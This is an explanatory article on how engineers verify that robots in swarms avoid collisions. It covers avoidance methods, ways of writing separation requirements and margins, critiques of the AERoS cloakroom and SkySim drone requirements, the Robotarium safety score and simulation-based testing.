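# Verifying that robots in a swarm do not collide: simulation, physical trials and runtime monitoring

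## Robot swarms and how they avoid collisions

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate mainly through local sensing and short-range communication, without a central plan for each robot. Engineers have built swarms of wheeled robots that fetch and carry objects, and swarms of drones that fly as a flock or cross one another's paths on separate tasks. Because nobody plans the individual routes in advance, developers cannot check them for crossings. They instead gather evidence that the robots will not collide by testing the control software in simulation, running trials on real robots, and monitoring the robots while they operate.

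Many large robot fleets fall outside this definition. Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, contrast swarms with warehouse fulfilment systems, where a central planner routes hundreds of mobile robots. Drone light shows are a disputed case. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, report that engineers tend to call a show a swarm because the drones coordinate successfully, while biologists and psychologists disagree because they look at how the coordination comes about. The second view is more useful for understanding collisions. Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, point out that the largest shows fly more than 5,000 drones, but on pre-programmed paths and with no real-time resolution of conflicts. An engineer can check those paths before take-off, which isn't possible for a swarm because its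 robots determine their paths as they move.

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, by Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), describes a University of Bristol swarm of five round robots, each 25 cm across, that runs a public cloakroom on a floor 3.7 m square. Each robot wanders at random until it finds a carrier (a small platform for coats), drives underneath, lifts it, and wanders again until it reaches the deposit zone along one wall. Cameras around the robot's rim detect other robots, carriers and walls, and sixteen infrared laser sensors measure short distances so that it can turn away from obstacles. *AERoS*, an earlier paper on the same cloakroom by Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), adds Bluetooth messages that tell a robot the approximate position or current state of others nearby, but no robot has a map of where all the others are.

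Balázs and colleagues flew 100 drones inside a circle of 125 m radius, each heading for its own series of destinations. Each drone broadcasts its position, velocity and destination to its neighbours several times a second and works out its own next move. This is harder than flocking, because drones in a flock travel in the same direction and so have low speeds relative to one another. *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier flock of 30 drones flying at 8 m/s. At that speed, two drones heading for different destinations can approach each other at 16 m/s.

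Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from the robots' interactions with one another and their surroundings, without being programmed into any single robot. *Automatic Design of Verifiable Robot Swarms* (Coppola, 2021) recounts a classic example from computer graphics. In 1987 Craig Reynolds gave simulated birds three rules: stay close to your neighbours, avoid getting too close, and match their direction of flight. The result looked very much like a flock, although no bird had a rule for forming one. Unwanted behaviour can arise in the same way. In the AERoS paper, Abeywickrama and colleagues trace how one robot's failure can spread through its neighbourhood and become a hazard for the whole swarm. They warn that the causes are much harder to separate in a real swarm than in their diagram.

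### One control cycle, and where it goes wrong

The controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings and the messages it receives into motion commands. It runs in a loop in which the robot senses, estimates positions, receives messages, chooses a velocity and moves. An error at any step can cause a collision.

Each robot first senses its surroundings, but a camera covers only part of them, and a drone flying beneath another can block the upper drone's downward-facing height sensor. If the sensors miss a neighbour, the robot cannot account for it in the rest of the cycle unless it receives the neighbour's position by radio.

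Next the controller turns raw readings into positions. Outdoors, a drone usually starts from satellite navigation, with an error that depends on the receiver and the conditions. Indoors, small drones can estimate where their neighbours are from the radio signals they exchange. According to Coppola, one such method cannot determine the relative position of two drones that fly parallel to each other. A drone that places its neighbour on the wrong side will swerve towards it when trying to avoid a collision.

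Messages arrive late or go missing. If a drone flying at 8 m/s reports its position and the message takes a second to arrive, the drone is 8 m from that position by then. The receiver can correct for this by assuming that the sender held its course, but this fails in the most important case, when the sender has just turned to avoid another drone.

Then the controller chooses a velocity. Balázs and colleagues add up three terms:

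$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{v}^{\text{repulsion}} + \mathbf{v}^{\text{friction}} + \mathbf{v}^{\text{self-drive}}$$

Repulsion pushes the drone away from neighbours that are too close, and friction reduces the difference in velocity between it and selected neighbours. The self-drive velocity starts at full speed, directly towards the destination. The controller then checks for any neighbour that is on a collision course, is approaching too fast for the drone to brake safely, and would come too close before the drone reaches its destination. It counts only neighbours that the drone is moving at least partly towards, because in other cases the neighbour is responsible for avoiding the collision. If there are several, the controller takes the most urgent, changes the self-drive velocity to the closest one that avoids that neighbour without increasing speed, and checks again. The scheme relies on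 every drone following the same rules, and a drone with a faulty or outdated controller breaks that assumption for all the drones around it.

Last, the robot has to move as commanded, and motors, wheels and wind all get in the way. Suppose two drones fly head-on at speed $v$, react after a delay $t$ and brake at $a$. They need a distance of

$$2\left(vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}\right)$$

to stop before they meet. With the values that Balázs and colleagues simulated (8 m/s, 1 s and 6 m/s²) this comes to about 26.7 m. Delay accounts for 16 m of it and braking for less than 11 m, so faster messages would help these drones more than stronger brakes. In the same simulations, traffic flowed best with 100 drones in a square 275 m wide, a typical spacing of 27.5 m. That leaves under a metre to spare, and drones closer together than average have to swerve because they can no longer stop.

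### Ways of avoiding a collision

The simplest rule is repulsion, where a robot moves away from every neighbour inside a set radius $R_0$, faster the closer the neighbour is. In the drone controller above, a neighbour at distance $d$ adds a velocity of $p(R_0 - d)$, where $p$ is a constant, and the controller sums these velocities over all neighbours in range. For example, if $R_0$ is 10 m and $p$ is 0.5 per second, a neighbour 6 m away adds 2 m/s in the direction away from it. The rule needs almost no computing and uses only positions. But it also drives robots away from their targets and can make the whole group oscillate, which is why Balázs and colleagues turn the push partly sideways and add the friction term. Coppola notes that attraction and repulsion can also balance, leaving the swarm stuck in a fixed formation.

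A velocity obstacle is the set of all velocities that would bring a robot into contact with a neighbour, assuming that the neighbour holds its course. The robot picks a velocity outside that set, usually the one nearest to its present velocity. If two robots' centres must stay a distance $R$ apart and are now $d$ apart, their relative velocity must not point within an angle $\arcsin(R/d)$ of the line between them. For $R$ = 2 m the angle is 11.5° at a distance of 10 m and 30° at 4 m, so a robot that waits has fewer safe velocities to choose from. When both robots apply this rule, they both swerve, find their old courses clear, and swing back into conflict. Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) addresses this by finding the smallest change in relative velocity that would clear the conflict and assigning half of it to each robot. For each neighbour, the robot rules out all velocities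 on one side of a line in the space of possible velocities. It then takes the permitted velocity closest to the one it would prefer. These methods depend on correct positions and velocities, and Coppola reports that developers allow for errors by making the robots larger in the calculation than they are.

A controller that plans ahead chooses a path instead of a single velocity. It predicts where the neighbours will be over the next few seconds, searches for a path that stays clear of them, carries out the first part and then plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. It can slow a robot early for a gap that has not opened yet. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) cites studies in which this kind of planning, combined with flocking rules, improved safety in cluttered surroundings. However, it takes more computing time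 and relies on forecasts. Balázs and colleagues keep their own planning short because wind, sensor noise and lost messages spoil long plans, and because the neighbours keep changing their plans. The largest drone swarm they knew of with collision-free path planning under real-time central control had 20 miniature drones, which flew indoors while a motion-capture system supplied accurate positions.

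Developers often combine these approaches. The 100-drone controller uses a method related to the velocity obstacle to keep conflicts rare, and repulsion to handle the rest. Some developers also add a safety filter, which changes an unsafe command just before the robot carries it out.

### Why two robots prove little about twenty

A swarm of $N$ robots contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs that could collide, so 20 robots make 190 pairs and 100 make 4,950. This count overstates the danger because most pairs in a large swarm are far apart. Balázs and colleagues increased a simulated swarm from 100 drones to 5,000 at the same average density, counting a collision when two drones came closer than a set distance. The number of pairs rose about 2,500-fold, while the number of collisions rose about 270-fold. Since the number of drones rose only 50-fold, each drone was involved in roughly five times as many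 collisions as before.

When a robot has more than one neighbour, its responses to them can also conflict. If two robots close in on a third from opposite sides and at equal distances, their repulsions cancel and the third stays where it is. Velocity obstacles can instead rule out every direction of travel. Suppose that six stationary robots are evenly spaced around a seventh, each 4 m from it, and that centres must stay at least 2 m apart. Each neighbour blocks 30° on either side of the line towards it, so together the six block the full circle. The robot in the middle can only stand still, which a wheeled robot or a hovering drone can do but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot. In looser crowds there may be an open direction, but it can lead straight at the next neighbour.

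Delays add up along a chain. If twenty robots travel in a line and each brakes half a second after the one ahead, the last begins to brake 9.5 seconds after the first. Reaction time and stopping distance also produce stop-and-go waves in road traffic. Many flocking models leave out communication delay, sensing noise and limits on motion, and *Flocking phase transition* notes that on real drones the group's coherence can break down abruptly.

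Testing a swarm rule with two robots can miss a fault that appears with three. In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) examined a rule for keeping a swarm together, under which a robot drives forward while it has radio contact with at least one other and turns back when it loses contact. With two robots moving in step, the rule always restored contact. With three, they found runs in which two robots drive off together while the third turns round and follows at the same speed, never catching up. The leading pair remain in contact with each other, so neither turns back. This fault concerns staying in contact rather than avoiding collisions.

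### Verification, validation and the limits of proof

Verification is checking that a system meets its specified requirements. Validation is checking that it does its intended job in the real world. Abeywickrama and colleagues draw this distinction, and their cloakroom offers an easy way to see why both matter. The robots are 25 cm across and the carriers on top of them 33 cm. A controller could meet a requirement written for the bare robots and still let two loaded ones knock their carriers together. (How to write a collision requirement properly is a subject of its own.)

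Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a formal model of a system has a stated property. One common technique, model checking, explores every state the model can reach and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks it. Dixon and colleagues used model checking to find the straggling third robot. Simulations and physical trials show only what happened on particular runs, so they can miss a fault in a situation nobody tried.

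Developers do not rely on proof alone, partly because the number of possible states grows rapidly as robots are added. Dixon and colleagues placed their robots on a grid of 5 by 5 squares with four headings and two modes of motion, which gives each robot 200 possible states. Two robots then have 40,000 joint states, three have 8 million, and twenty would have about $10^{46}$. Better abstractions can reduce these numbers considerably.

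The other difficulty is that a proof covers a model of the robot, which even unlimited computing power would not change. In Dixon and colleagues' model of two robots, the property held when the robots moved simultaneously but failed when they took turns under the same rule. They judged simultaneous movement to be closer to reality because the real robots check their connections several times per movement step. That judgement about hardware is sensible, but it comes from observing robots and could not come from a proof. The cloakroom study's state machine has a similar limit. A robot enters an "avoidance" state with a certain probability at each time step, but the state machine does not include the distance between robots, so a proof about it would not establish whether two robots touch.

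Three methods provide evidence that proof does not. Simulation runs the controller on simulated robots, often thousands of times, with physics that the developers wrote. A prescriptive physical trial runs the same controller on real robots after the testers have fixed the starting positions, commands, faults and pass criterion. A runtime monitor is a program that checks during operation whether a stated property holds or is about to fail.

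Researchers have used these methods very unevenly. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), who flew eight drones outdoors themselves, surveyed 330 papers that presented new methods for swarm control, verification or task management. Only 8% (about 26 papers) included any outdoor experiment, and 1% (about three) flew more than three drones. The survey, reported in one sentence and a footnote, covers papers tagged "multi-robot" or "swarm" from five years of four conferences. The papers are not listed, so readers cannot recheck the count. Journal articles are excluded, including the 30-drone flocking work in *Science Robotics*. The 8% also leaves out indoor trials with real robots, so it does not measure how many methods have been tried on hardware. Even so, only a very large error would change the conclusion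 that most of these methods have no published test in wind, with satellite-navigation error, or over the kind of radio link that drops messages outdoors.

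## What counts as a collision and how the requirement is written

Developers have to decide which events count as collisions before they can test for them. The obvious choice is any contact between two robots. Some developers count only harmful contact, where the impact speed or energy exceeds a limit. Others count near misses, where two robots come closer than a set distance without touching. Some programs can also report predicted collisions, where two robots could touch within the next few seconds.

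The choice can decide whether a test passes. Take two of the cloakroom robots, each 25 cm across, in three short runs:

| What happens | No contact | No contact above 0.5 m/s | Centres never within 35 cm | No predicted collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They brake late and bump at 0.1 m/s | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| They pass each other with centres 30 cm apart | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A monitor raises an alarm and they stop with centres 60 cm apart | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

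Counting only harmful contact makes sense for robots that can withstand minor collisions. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory where outside researchers run experiments on shared robots over the internet. Before an experiment runs on the robots, a simulation estimates damage from the kinetic energy they would lose in collisions. The estimate is compared with limits for each robot and for the whole swarm, so an experiment with a few light bumps can go ahead.

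The cloakroom robots can hit harder. *DOTS* (Jones, Milner and colleagues, 2022) gives each robot a mass of 3 kg, a payload of up to 2 kg and a top speed of 2 m/s. When two robots of equal mass $m$ meet head-on at closing speed $v$ (the speed at which the gap between them shrinks), the impact can absorb at most $mv^2/4$ of their kinetic energy. At a closing speed of 0.5 m/s, that is 0.19 J for empty robots and 0.31 J for fully loaded ones. If both robots are at top speed, the closing speed is 4 m/s and the limits rise to 12 J and 20 J. A speed limit is easier to check than an energy limit, but it doesn't account for the robots' loads.

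The near miss is a measure from aviation, where collisions are too rare to count. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) gives the usual definition: two aircraft come within 500 ft (about 150 m) of each other horizontally and 100 ft (about 30 m) vertically. It puts the chance that a near miss is also a collision below one in ten. A study of air taxis, *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), uses about one in 200. Developers can therefore infer little about collisions from a count of near misses until they know the ratio for their own vehicles.

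The aviation limits are far too wide for a swarm. Balázs and colleagues flew 100 drones in a circle 250 m across, so most pairs at similar heights would have counted as a near miss most of the time. Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues argue in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that the limits overstate the collision risk between small drones, and they propose smaller limits.

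Sources differ on where the aviation limits came from. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) traces both to pilots' reports of about 4,500 near misses in 1968. In the fuller history given by Weinert and colleagues, the group that studied those reports used a single distance of 500 ft, and the separate vertical limit came from a 1983 safety study, with aircraft size as one of the main considerations. Weinert and colleagues also cite eight papers that use the term without defining it.

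A change in the number of predicted collisions may come from the monitoring program rather than the swarm. Phillips and colleagues count a predicted collision when the reachable sets of two drones overlap. A drone's reachable set contains every state it could be in during a coming period (four seconds in their flights), given its present state, a motion model and stated errors. They enclose the set in a box that is somewhat too large, which makes it less likely to leave out a real danger but causes false alarms. In one comparison using the same starting states, the boxes of two drones overlapped when the computer had 0.001 s to calculate them, but not when it had 0.05 s.

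### The separation property and its margin

Let $p_i(t)$ be the position of robot $i$'s centre at time $t$. The basic requirement for a run of length $T$ is

$$\lVert p_i(t) - p_j(t) \rVert > D \quad \text{for all } t \in [0,T] \text{ and all pairs } i \neq j$$

The centres of any two robots must stay more than $D$ apart at all times. If one pair breaks this rule, even for an instant, the whole run fails.

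A requirement that covers "every moment" is hard to check because a log contains only samples. If the gap between two robots shrinks at 1 m/s and then grows at the same speed, it can fall by 0.5 m and recover between samples taken a second apart. At 100 samples a second, the fall is at most 5 mm. For their physical cloakroom trials, Abeywickrama and colleagues reduced the recorded positions from about 100 a second to one a second. That was reasonable for measuring how long robots spent near a fire exit, but it could easily hide a collision.

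The signed margin is the smallest separation in the run minus $D$:

$$m = \min_{t,\; i \neq j} \lVert p_i(t) - p_j(t) \rVert - D$$

A positive margin is a pass, and its size shows how much room was left. Suppose $D$ is 0.25 m and two controllers each pass 100 runs, one with a smallest separation of 0.26 m and the other with 0.60 m. Their margins are 1 cm and 35 cm, so a 2 cm disturbance could make the first controller fail. If the margin shrinks as developers add robots, they have a warning before the first collision. They can also search for the starting positions that make the margin smallest, which is much harder when the only results are pass and fail.

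The margin comes from the single worst instant, so it leaves out how fast the robots were moving and how long they stayed close. Larger swarms and longer runs also tend to have smaller margins, simply because there are more chances of a close pass.

For remotely controlled aircraft, *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021) uses a "penetration integral", which combines how deeply an aircraft enters a protected zone with how long it stays there. A simpler version for a swarm would integrate $1 - d/D$ over the time that the separation $d$ between two robots is below $D$. With $D$ at 0.8 m, a half-second dip to 0.4 m scores at most 0.25 s, while a minute at 0.64 m scores 12 s. By margin, the dip is the worse event, at −0.40 m compared with −0.16 m.

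### Working out D

Two round robots touch when the distance between their centres equals the sum of their radii, which is 0.25 m for two empty cloakroom robots. If accurate cameras around the room track the robots, testers can set $D$ to that value plus a small tracking error. A robot that relies on its own estimates needs a larger $D$, because those estimates are inexact and late:

$$D = r_i + r_j + e_i + e_j + v\tau$$

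Here $r$ is a robot's radius, $e$ its largest position error, $v$ the closing speed, and $\tau$ the delay between measuring and acting.

Jones and colleagues had a robot locate itself from markers on the walls and found errors of up to 62 mm along each axis. If both axes are at their worst together, the error is 88 mm. Camera images took up to 79 ms on average to reach the robot's computer, so 100 ms is a reasonable minimum once processing and control are included. For two robots that approach each other at 0.5 m/s each,

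$$D = 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.088 + 0.088 + (1.0 \times 0.1) \approx 0.53 \text{ m}$$

This is twice the contact distance, and it doesn't include braking distance. The robots limit their acceleration to 2 m/s², so each needs about 6 cm to stop, and they must begin braking at an estimated separation of 0.65 m. When both robots are moving at their top speed of 2 m/s, the same calculation gives 2.8 m, which is close to the 3 m range of their proximity sensors.

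The carriers are 33 cm squares, so their corners reach 23 cm from the centre and two of them can touch when the robots' centres are 47 cm apart. This raises $D$ to 0.74 m at the slower speed. The simpler of the two cloakroom simulators models carriers as circles 25 cm across, so it would miss a collision between two carriers if the robots beneath them did not touch.

For drones outdoors, position error and delay usually matter more than size. Phillips and colleagues allowed for 1.5 m of position error per drone, and their messages took 0.3 to 0.6 s on average to arrive. Two of their drones flying head-on at full speed close at 20 m/s, or 10 m in half a second. Adding 3 m for the two drones' position errors makes $D$ 13 m, before counting the drones' bodies.

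### The SkySim drones

In *SkySim*, Shibu, Saleh and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 30 palm-sized Crazyflie drones controlled by commands in ordinary English. A language model turns each command into target positions, and a safety filter sets the drones' velocities 20 times a second. The filter pulls each drone towards its target at a speed proportional to its distance from the target. When two drones are less than 0.8 m apart, it also pushes each away from the other at $2(0.8 - d)$ metres per second, where $d$ is the distance between them in metres.

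Shibu and colleagues describe the 0.8 m both as part of a "hard safety constraint" and as an activation buffer. Only the second description fits the equations. The push is zero at 0.8 m, so the drones must come closer than that before the filter does anything to separate them. Suppose that two drones have orders to fly to the same point. Each ends up $d/2$ from it, and with the published settings the pull and the push balance when

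$$\frac{d}{2} = 2(0.8 - d)$$

which gives $d$ = 0.64 m. The two drones would hover there, 16 cm inside the buffer but nowhere near touching.

When Shibu and colleagues sent ten drones to one point, the separation between drones briefly fell slightly below 0.8 m. It also fell below 0.8 m in dense formations. The team reports no contact in any run. These runs fail if the required minimum separation $D$ is 0.8 m but pass if $D$ is the contact distance, provided that the contact distance is correct.

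The collision threshold used by Shibu and colleagues is too small. They compare the smallest distance between drones with a "physical collision limit" of about 55 mm, which they label as the radius of one drone. But two discs with a radius of 55 mm touch when their centres are 110 mm apart, and the drone's actual radius is larger. The specifications in Bitcraze's *Crazyflie 2.1 Brushless* give 100 mm between diagonally opposite motors and a propeller size of 55 mm. The propeller tips therefore reach 50 + 27.5 = 77.5 mm from the centre, and two drones at the same height can touch at up to 155 mm. A pair 100 mm apart could have overlapping propellers and still pass the 55 mm test.

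This does not mean that the simulated drones touched. The slight dip in the ten-drone test suggests a gap of more than half a metre between drones. The dense formations are less clear, because the paper plots their smallest separation but does not give the lowest value. The simulated positions were also free of noise. On real drones, $D$ would have to include position error and the 5 cm that two drones closing at 1 m/s cover between filter updates.

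### The AERoS collision requirements

In the AERoS paper, Abeywickrama and colleagues offer example safety requirements for a cloakroom swarm, which a safety engineer reviewed. Four of them limit high-impact collisions, meaning those with V above 0.5 m/s:

- fewer than one in a day of faultless operation
- fewer than two in a day of faulty operation
- an increase of under 0.1% across a day's operation when 10% of the robots lose all communication
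- an increase of under 0.1% across a day's operation when half of the wheel motors fail in 50% of the robots.

To check the faultless limit, testers would have to record every contact and its speed for a whole day. "Fewer than one" means none, unless it refers to an average over many days. Abeywickrama and colleagues do not define V, which could be the speed of one robot or the closing speed. If two robots meet head-on at 0.3 m/s each, they close at 0.6 m/s, so the collision is above 0.5 m/s only if V is the closing speed. If a robot at 0.6 m/s runs into the back of one at 0.5 m/s, the closing speed is 0.1 m/s, and the collision is above 0.5 m/s only if V is the speed of one robot. Closing speed is the better choice because it determines the energy of the impact. Abeywickrama and colleagues also suggest verifying this requirement by maximum collision force, but force would need its own sensor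 and limit.

Testers would also need a list of faults for the faulty day. A day is faulty whether one robot loses its radio or half the swarm loses motors, but nobody would expect the same number of collisions in both cases.

The percentage limits need a baseline, but a swarm that meets the faultless limit may have had no collisions, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. If the baseline is instead an average of one collision every two days, an increase of 0.1% is one extra collision in 2,000 days, and testers would need millions of recorded collisions to detect it reliably. The percentage limits are also hard to reconcile with the allowance for a faulty day, which permits one collision where a faultless day permits none.

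The fractions are also hard to apply in practice. In a swarm of five, 10% is half a robot, and the cloakroom robots have three wheels each, so exactly half of their motors cannot fail. An absolute limit would be easier to test, such as a maximum number of high-impact contacts per 1,000 hours with one robot in ten unable to communicate. The later cloakroom study didn't settle these questions because it left out the requirements on collisions. It took a requirement on stationary robots from the AERoS paper and added one of its own on fire exits.

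### Rates and operating domains

A collision rate needs a unit, such as collisions per swarm-day or per robot-hour. Five robots working an eight-hour day complete 40 robot-hours, and 20 robots complete 160. A limit of one collision per swarm-day therefore allows one per 40 robot-hours in the small swarm but only one per 160 in the large swarm, which also has 19 times as many pairs of robots that could collide. A limit per robot-hour lets the total number of collisions grow with the swarm. That may suit an owner who budgets for repairs to each robot, but the manager of a public venue probably cares more about how often any collision happens.

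In aviation, safety is often measured per encounter. The risk ratio is the probability of a near miss when a collision avoidance system is in use, divided by the probability when it is not. If 100 of 1,000 simulated encounters end in a near miss without the system and 5 do with it, the ratio is 0.05. The ratio measures how well the system resolves conflicts, but not how often conflicts arise. A controller that halves the risk per encounter but triples the number of encounters produces 50% more near misses.

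"Encounter" also needs a definition. Weinert and colleagues report that aviation has traditionally defined it as a situation in which a collision is likely within 15 to 60 seconds. In 15 seconds, two cloakroom robots closing at 1 m/s would cover 15 m, which is four times the width of their room.

The requirement also needs an operating domain, the conditions under which the claim holds. The AERoS requirements cover dry, smooth floors with slopes of up to 20 degrees, steps of up to 0.5 cm, and up to four objects per square metre, counting both boxes and robots. The cloakroom trials had five robots and three carriers on 13.7 m² (about 0.6 per square metre), so their results cannot support a claim about a floor nearly seven times as crowded. At four objects per square metre the typical spacing is 0.5 m, so if most of the objects were robots, they could not keep the 0.53 m calculated above even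 when stationary.

A testable requirement might read: "On a flat, dry floor 3.7 m square, five unloaded robots driving at up to 0.5 m/s without faults shall have no more than one contact above a closing speed of 0.5 m/s per 1,000 robot-hours." This swarm accumulates 1,000 robot-hours in 200 hours of running, but testers would need to run it for longer to show that it meets the required rate.

### The swarm that never moves

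Robots that start more than $D$ apart and never move always satisfy the separation property. Any requirement that only forbids events has this weakness, which developers can address by also requiring the robots to make progress.

The AERoS paper limits how long robots may stay still outside the delivery site. At any time, fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the site, meaning that they have not moved for more than 10 seconds. Every robot outside the site must also move at least once every 100 seconds. In a swarm of five, the first rule allows no stationary robots, so a single robot that pauses for 11 seconds breaks it. In a swarm of 20, one robot may be stationary at a time.

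These rules prohibit robots from standing still in the middle of the room, but they exempt the delivery site, where the robots start in the cloakroom trials. A swarm that is never switched on would therefore satisfy both the collision and the stationary-robot requirements.

Robots can also keep moving without achieving anything, a condition called livelock. For example, two robots that shuffle back and forth in front of each other never count as stationary. In the simpler cloakroom simulation, Abeywickrama and colleagues found that robots were more often avoiding obstacles than searching for, picking up or delivering carriers, and they warned that this could lead to livelock.

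A stronger progress requirement counts finished work. For the cloakroom it could be that every carrier reaches the deposit zone within a time $T_{\max}$:

$$\text{for every carrier } k \text{, there is a } t \le T_{\max} \text{ at which } k \text{ is in the deposit zone}$$

A swarm that is motionless or in livelock fails this. The AERoS paper lists delivery rate as a possible performance measure, so testers could collect the data with little extra work.

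Another reason drones need a progress requirement is that they cannot hover indefinitely. Bitcraze lists the Crazyflie's flight time as 10 minutes. Shibu and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can trap drones before they reach their targets, and a trapped drone stays clear of the others only until its battery runs low. Developers should check separation and progress in the same runs with the same settings. Otherwise they could use a very cautious controller to pass the separation test and a reckless one to pass the progress test.

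## Testing swarm controllers in simulation

Simulation lets developers test a controller in situations that would be slow or dangerous to set up with real robots. Researchers also study it more often than real-world testing. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers and found 43 on simulation-based testing and 13 on testing in the real world.

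### A simulated campaign, step by step

Suppose that developers want to test five cloakroom robots that start around the edge of the room and must each cross to the far side. Every route passes through the middle, so all ten pairs of robots come into conflict at about the same time. Shibu and colleagues ran a similar test in which ten simulated drones swapped places with the drones opposite them. The campaign has six steps:

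1. Build the model. It contains each robot's size, top speed and acceleration, what its sensors can detect, and how long messages take to arrive.
2. Write the scenario, which fixes the starting positions, the commands, the length of the run and the pass criterion.
3. Vary it at random. For each run, the program shifts the starting positions by a few centimetres and draws new sensor errors and message delays. It also stores the seed, the number that starts the random generator, so that developers can recreate the run.
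4. Run the controller until the robots arrive or the time is up.
5. Calculate the separation of every pair at every time step and compare the smallest value with $D$.
6. Repeat with a new seed, then move on to the next scenario.

For a one-minute run with 100 time steps a second, step 5 requires calculating 60,000 distances. The program should calculate them from the true positions in the simulator, which the robots never receive. If it used the robots' own estimates, it would miss the collisions that wrong estimates cause. With the true positions, $D$ can be the contact distance of 0.25 m instead of the 0.53 m that allows for errors and delays.

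Chur and colleagues count the state after the test as part of a test case, so the program should also record whether every robot arrived. The developers need to be able to repeat the campaign on the next version of the controller. MazraehKhatiri (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, describes a tool that keeps each test in a single text file listing the robot's settings, the simulated world, the mission, the expected outcome and the number of repetitions.

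### Low-fidelity, high-fidelity and software-in-the-loop simulation

Low-fidelity simulation simplifies physics and sensing to run faster, while high-fidelity simulation models them in detail but takes more computation. Software-in-the-loop simulation runs the same control software as the real robot, and developers can use it at either level of fidelity.

| Simulation | What it represents | What it leaves out | A collision it could miss |
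|---|---|---|---|
| Low-fidelity | Positions, speeds and simple sensing ranges | Wheel slip, motor response, detailed sensor errors and often the robot's real software | A robot's wheels slip as it brakes |
| High-fidelity | Friction, motors and sensor readings | Anything the developers did not model or measure | A drone sinks in the downwash of another, if the model has no airflow between drones |
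| Software-in-the-loop | The robot's own control software | The robot's processor, sensors and radio hardware | A small onboard computer falls behind and the robot reacts late |

Simulators differ enormously in speed. For a York doctoral thesis, *Supporting Validation of UAV Sense-and-Avoid Algorithms*, Zou (2016) simulated 100,000 encounters between drones in about 400 seconds on an ordinary PC. MazraehKhatiri ran the real software of PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, in a physics simulator. One arrangement of obstacles took an average of 388 seconds, with ten runs in parallel. Zou's simulator could simulate more than 90,000 encounters in that time.

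Detailed simulation also scales badly with swarm size. According to *Towards applied swarm robotics*, the popular simulator Gazebo often struggles with more than a few dozen robots. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* argues that high-fidelity simulation of thousands of robots needs more computing power than anyone can reasonably provide.

A crude simulator can still help developers choose which physical trials to run. In *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors*, Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2024) simulated 56 combinations of speed and turning rate for robots meant to form a rotating circle. The simulated robots formed a good circle, a stretched one, colliding clusters or separate groups. The team then tried nine combinations on real robots, and five turned out as predicted. Guessing among the four outcomes would have got about two right, so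 the simulator was useful, but not nearly reliable enough to approve a controller.

### Random sampling and the Robotarium safety score

Random sampling draws the conditions for each run from set ranges or distributions, whatever the earlier runs showed. In 2016, the laboratory described in *The Robotarium* used it to decide which visitors' programs could drive the robots without protection. The simulator ran each experiment 50 times, with random noise in the robots' motion, their starting positions and the readings of the overhead camera. It then calculated the damage $D$ (a different quantity from the minimum separation) as the kinetic energy lost in contacts:

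$$D = \sum_i \sum_k I_i(k)\,\frac{m}{2}\left[v_i^2(k) - v_i^2(k+1)\right]$$

Here $m$ is a robot's mass and $v_i(k)$ is the speed of robot $i$ at time step $k$. $I_i(k)$ is 1 if the robot is touching something and 0 if it is not. The safety score compares the damage with a limit:

$$S = 1 - \frac{D}{D_{\max}}$$

Each robot also had its own score, with its own limit. By default, the robots ran with a safety filter based on barrier functions. If the swarm's score and all the individual scores were positive, the experiment could run without the filter, and minor collisions were allowed.

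The robots weigh 60 g and have a top speed of 0.1 m/s, so each carries at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.06 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0003 \text{ J} = 300 \text{ µJ}$$

*The Robotarium* gives no values for the limits, so suppose they are 1,500 µJ for a swarm of ten and 400 µJ for each robot. If two robots collide head-on at top speed and stop completely in every run, $D$ is 600 µJ and $S$ is 0.6. Those two robots each score 0.25. All the scores are positive, so this experiment could run without the filter even though it always includes a full-speed crash.

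The score is also an average over the 50 runs, so it can hide a rare but serious event. Suppose 49 runs are free of contact and in the other all ten robots pile up at top speed. That run causes 3,000 µJ of damage, twice the limit, and would score −1 by itself. The average damage over the 50 runs is only 60 µJ, which gives a score of 0.96. Developers who use a score like this should look at the worst run as well as the average.

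A footnote in *The Robotarium* gives 9.9 µJ as the most energy that one robot can lose by hitting a wall, about a thirtieth of the figure calculated above. If the laboratory set its limits from the lower figure, they were stricter than intended, which is safer than being too loose.

The rule made sense for these robots because they can hardly damage one another. An empty cloakroom robot at top speed carries 6 J, 20,000 times as much energy as one of these robots, and a drone that touches another may fall out of the air. The score also excludes near misses, so two robots that pass a millimetre apart in all 50 runs get a perfect 1.

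Fifty runs are too few to rule out rare collisions. A controller that causes a collision in 1% of runs has a 61% chance of completing 50 runs without one. Pickem, Wang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* that even a small probability of collision becomes a near-certainty in continuous operation. At 1% per experiment, the chance of at least one collision in 500 experiments is over 99%.

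### Searching for close encounters

Search-based testing uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. It scores each run higher the closer the robots come together, keeps the highest-scoring runs, changes them slightly and tries again. Evolutionary search does this with a population of runs and also combines parts of one run with parts of another.

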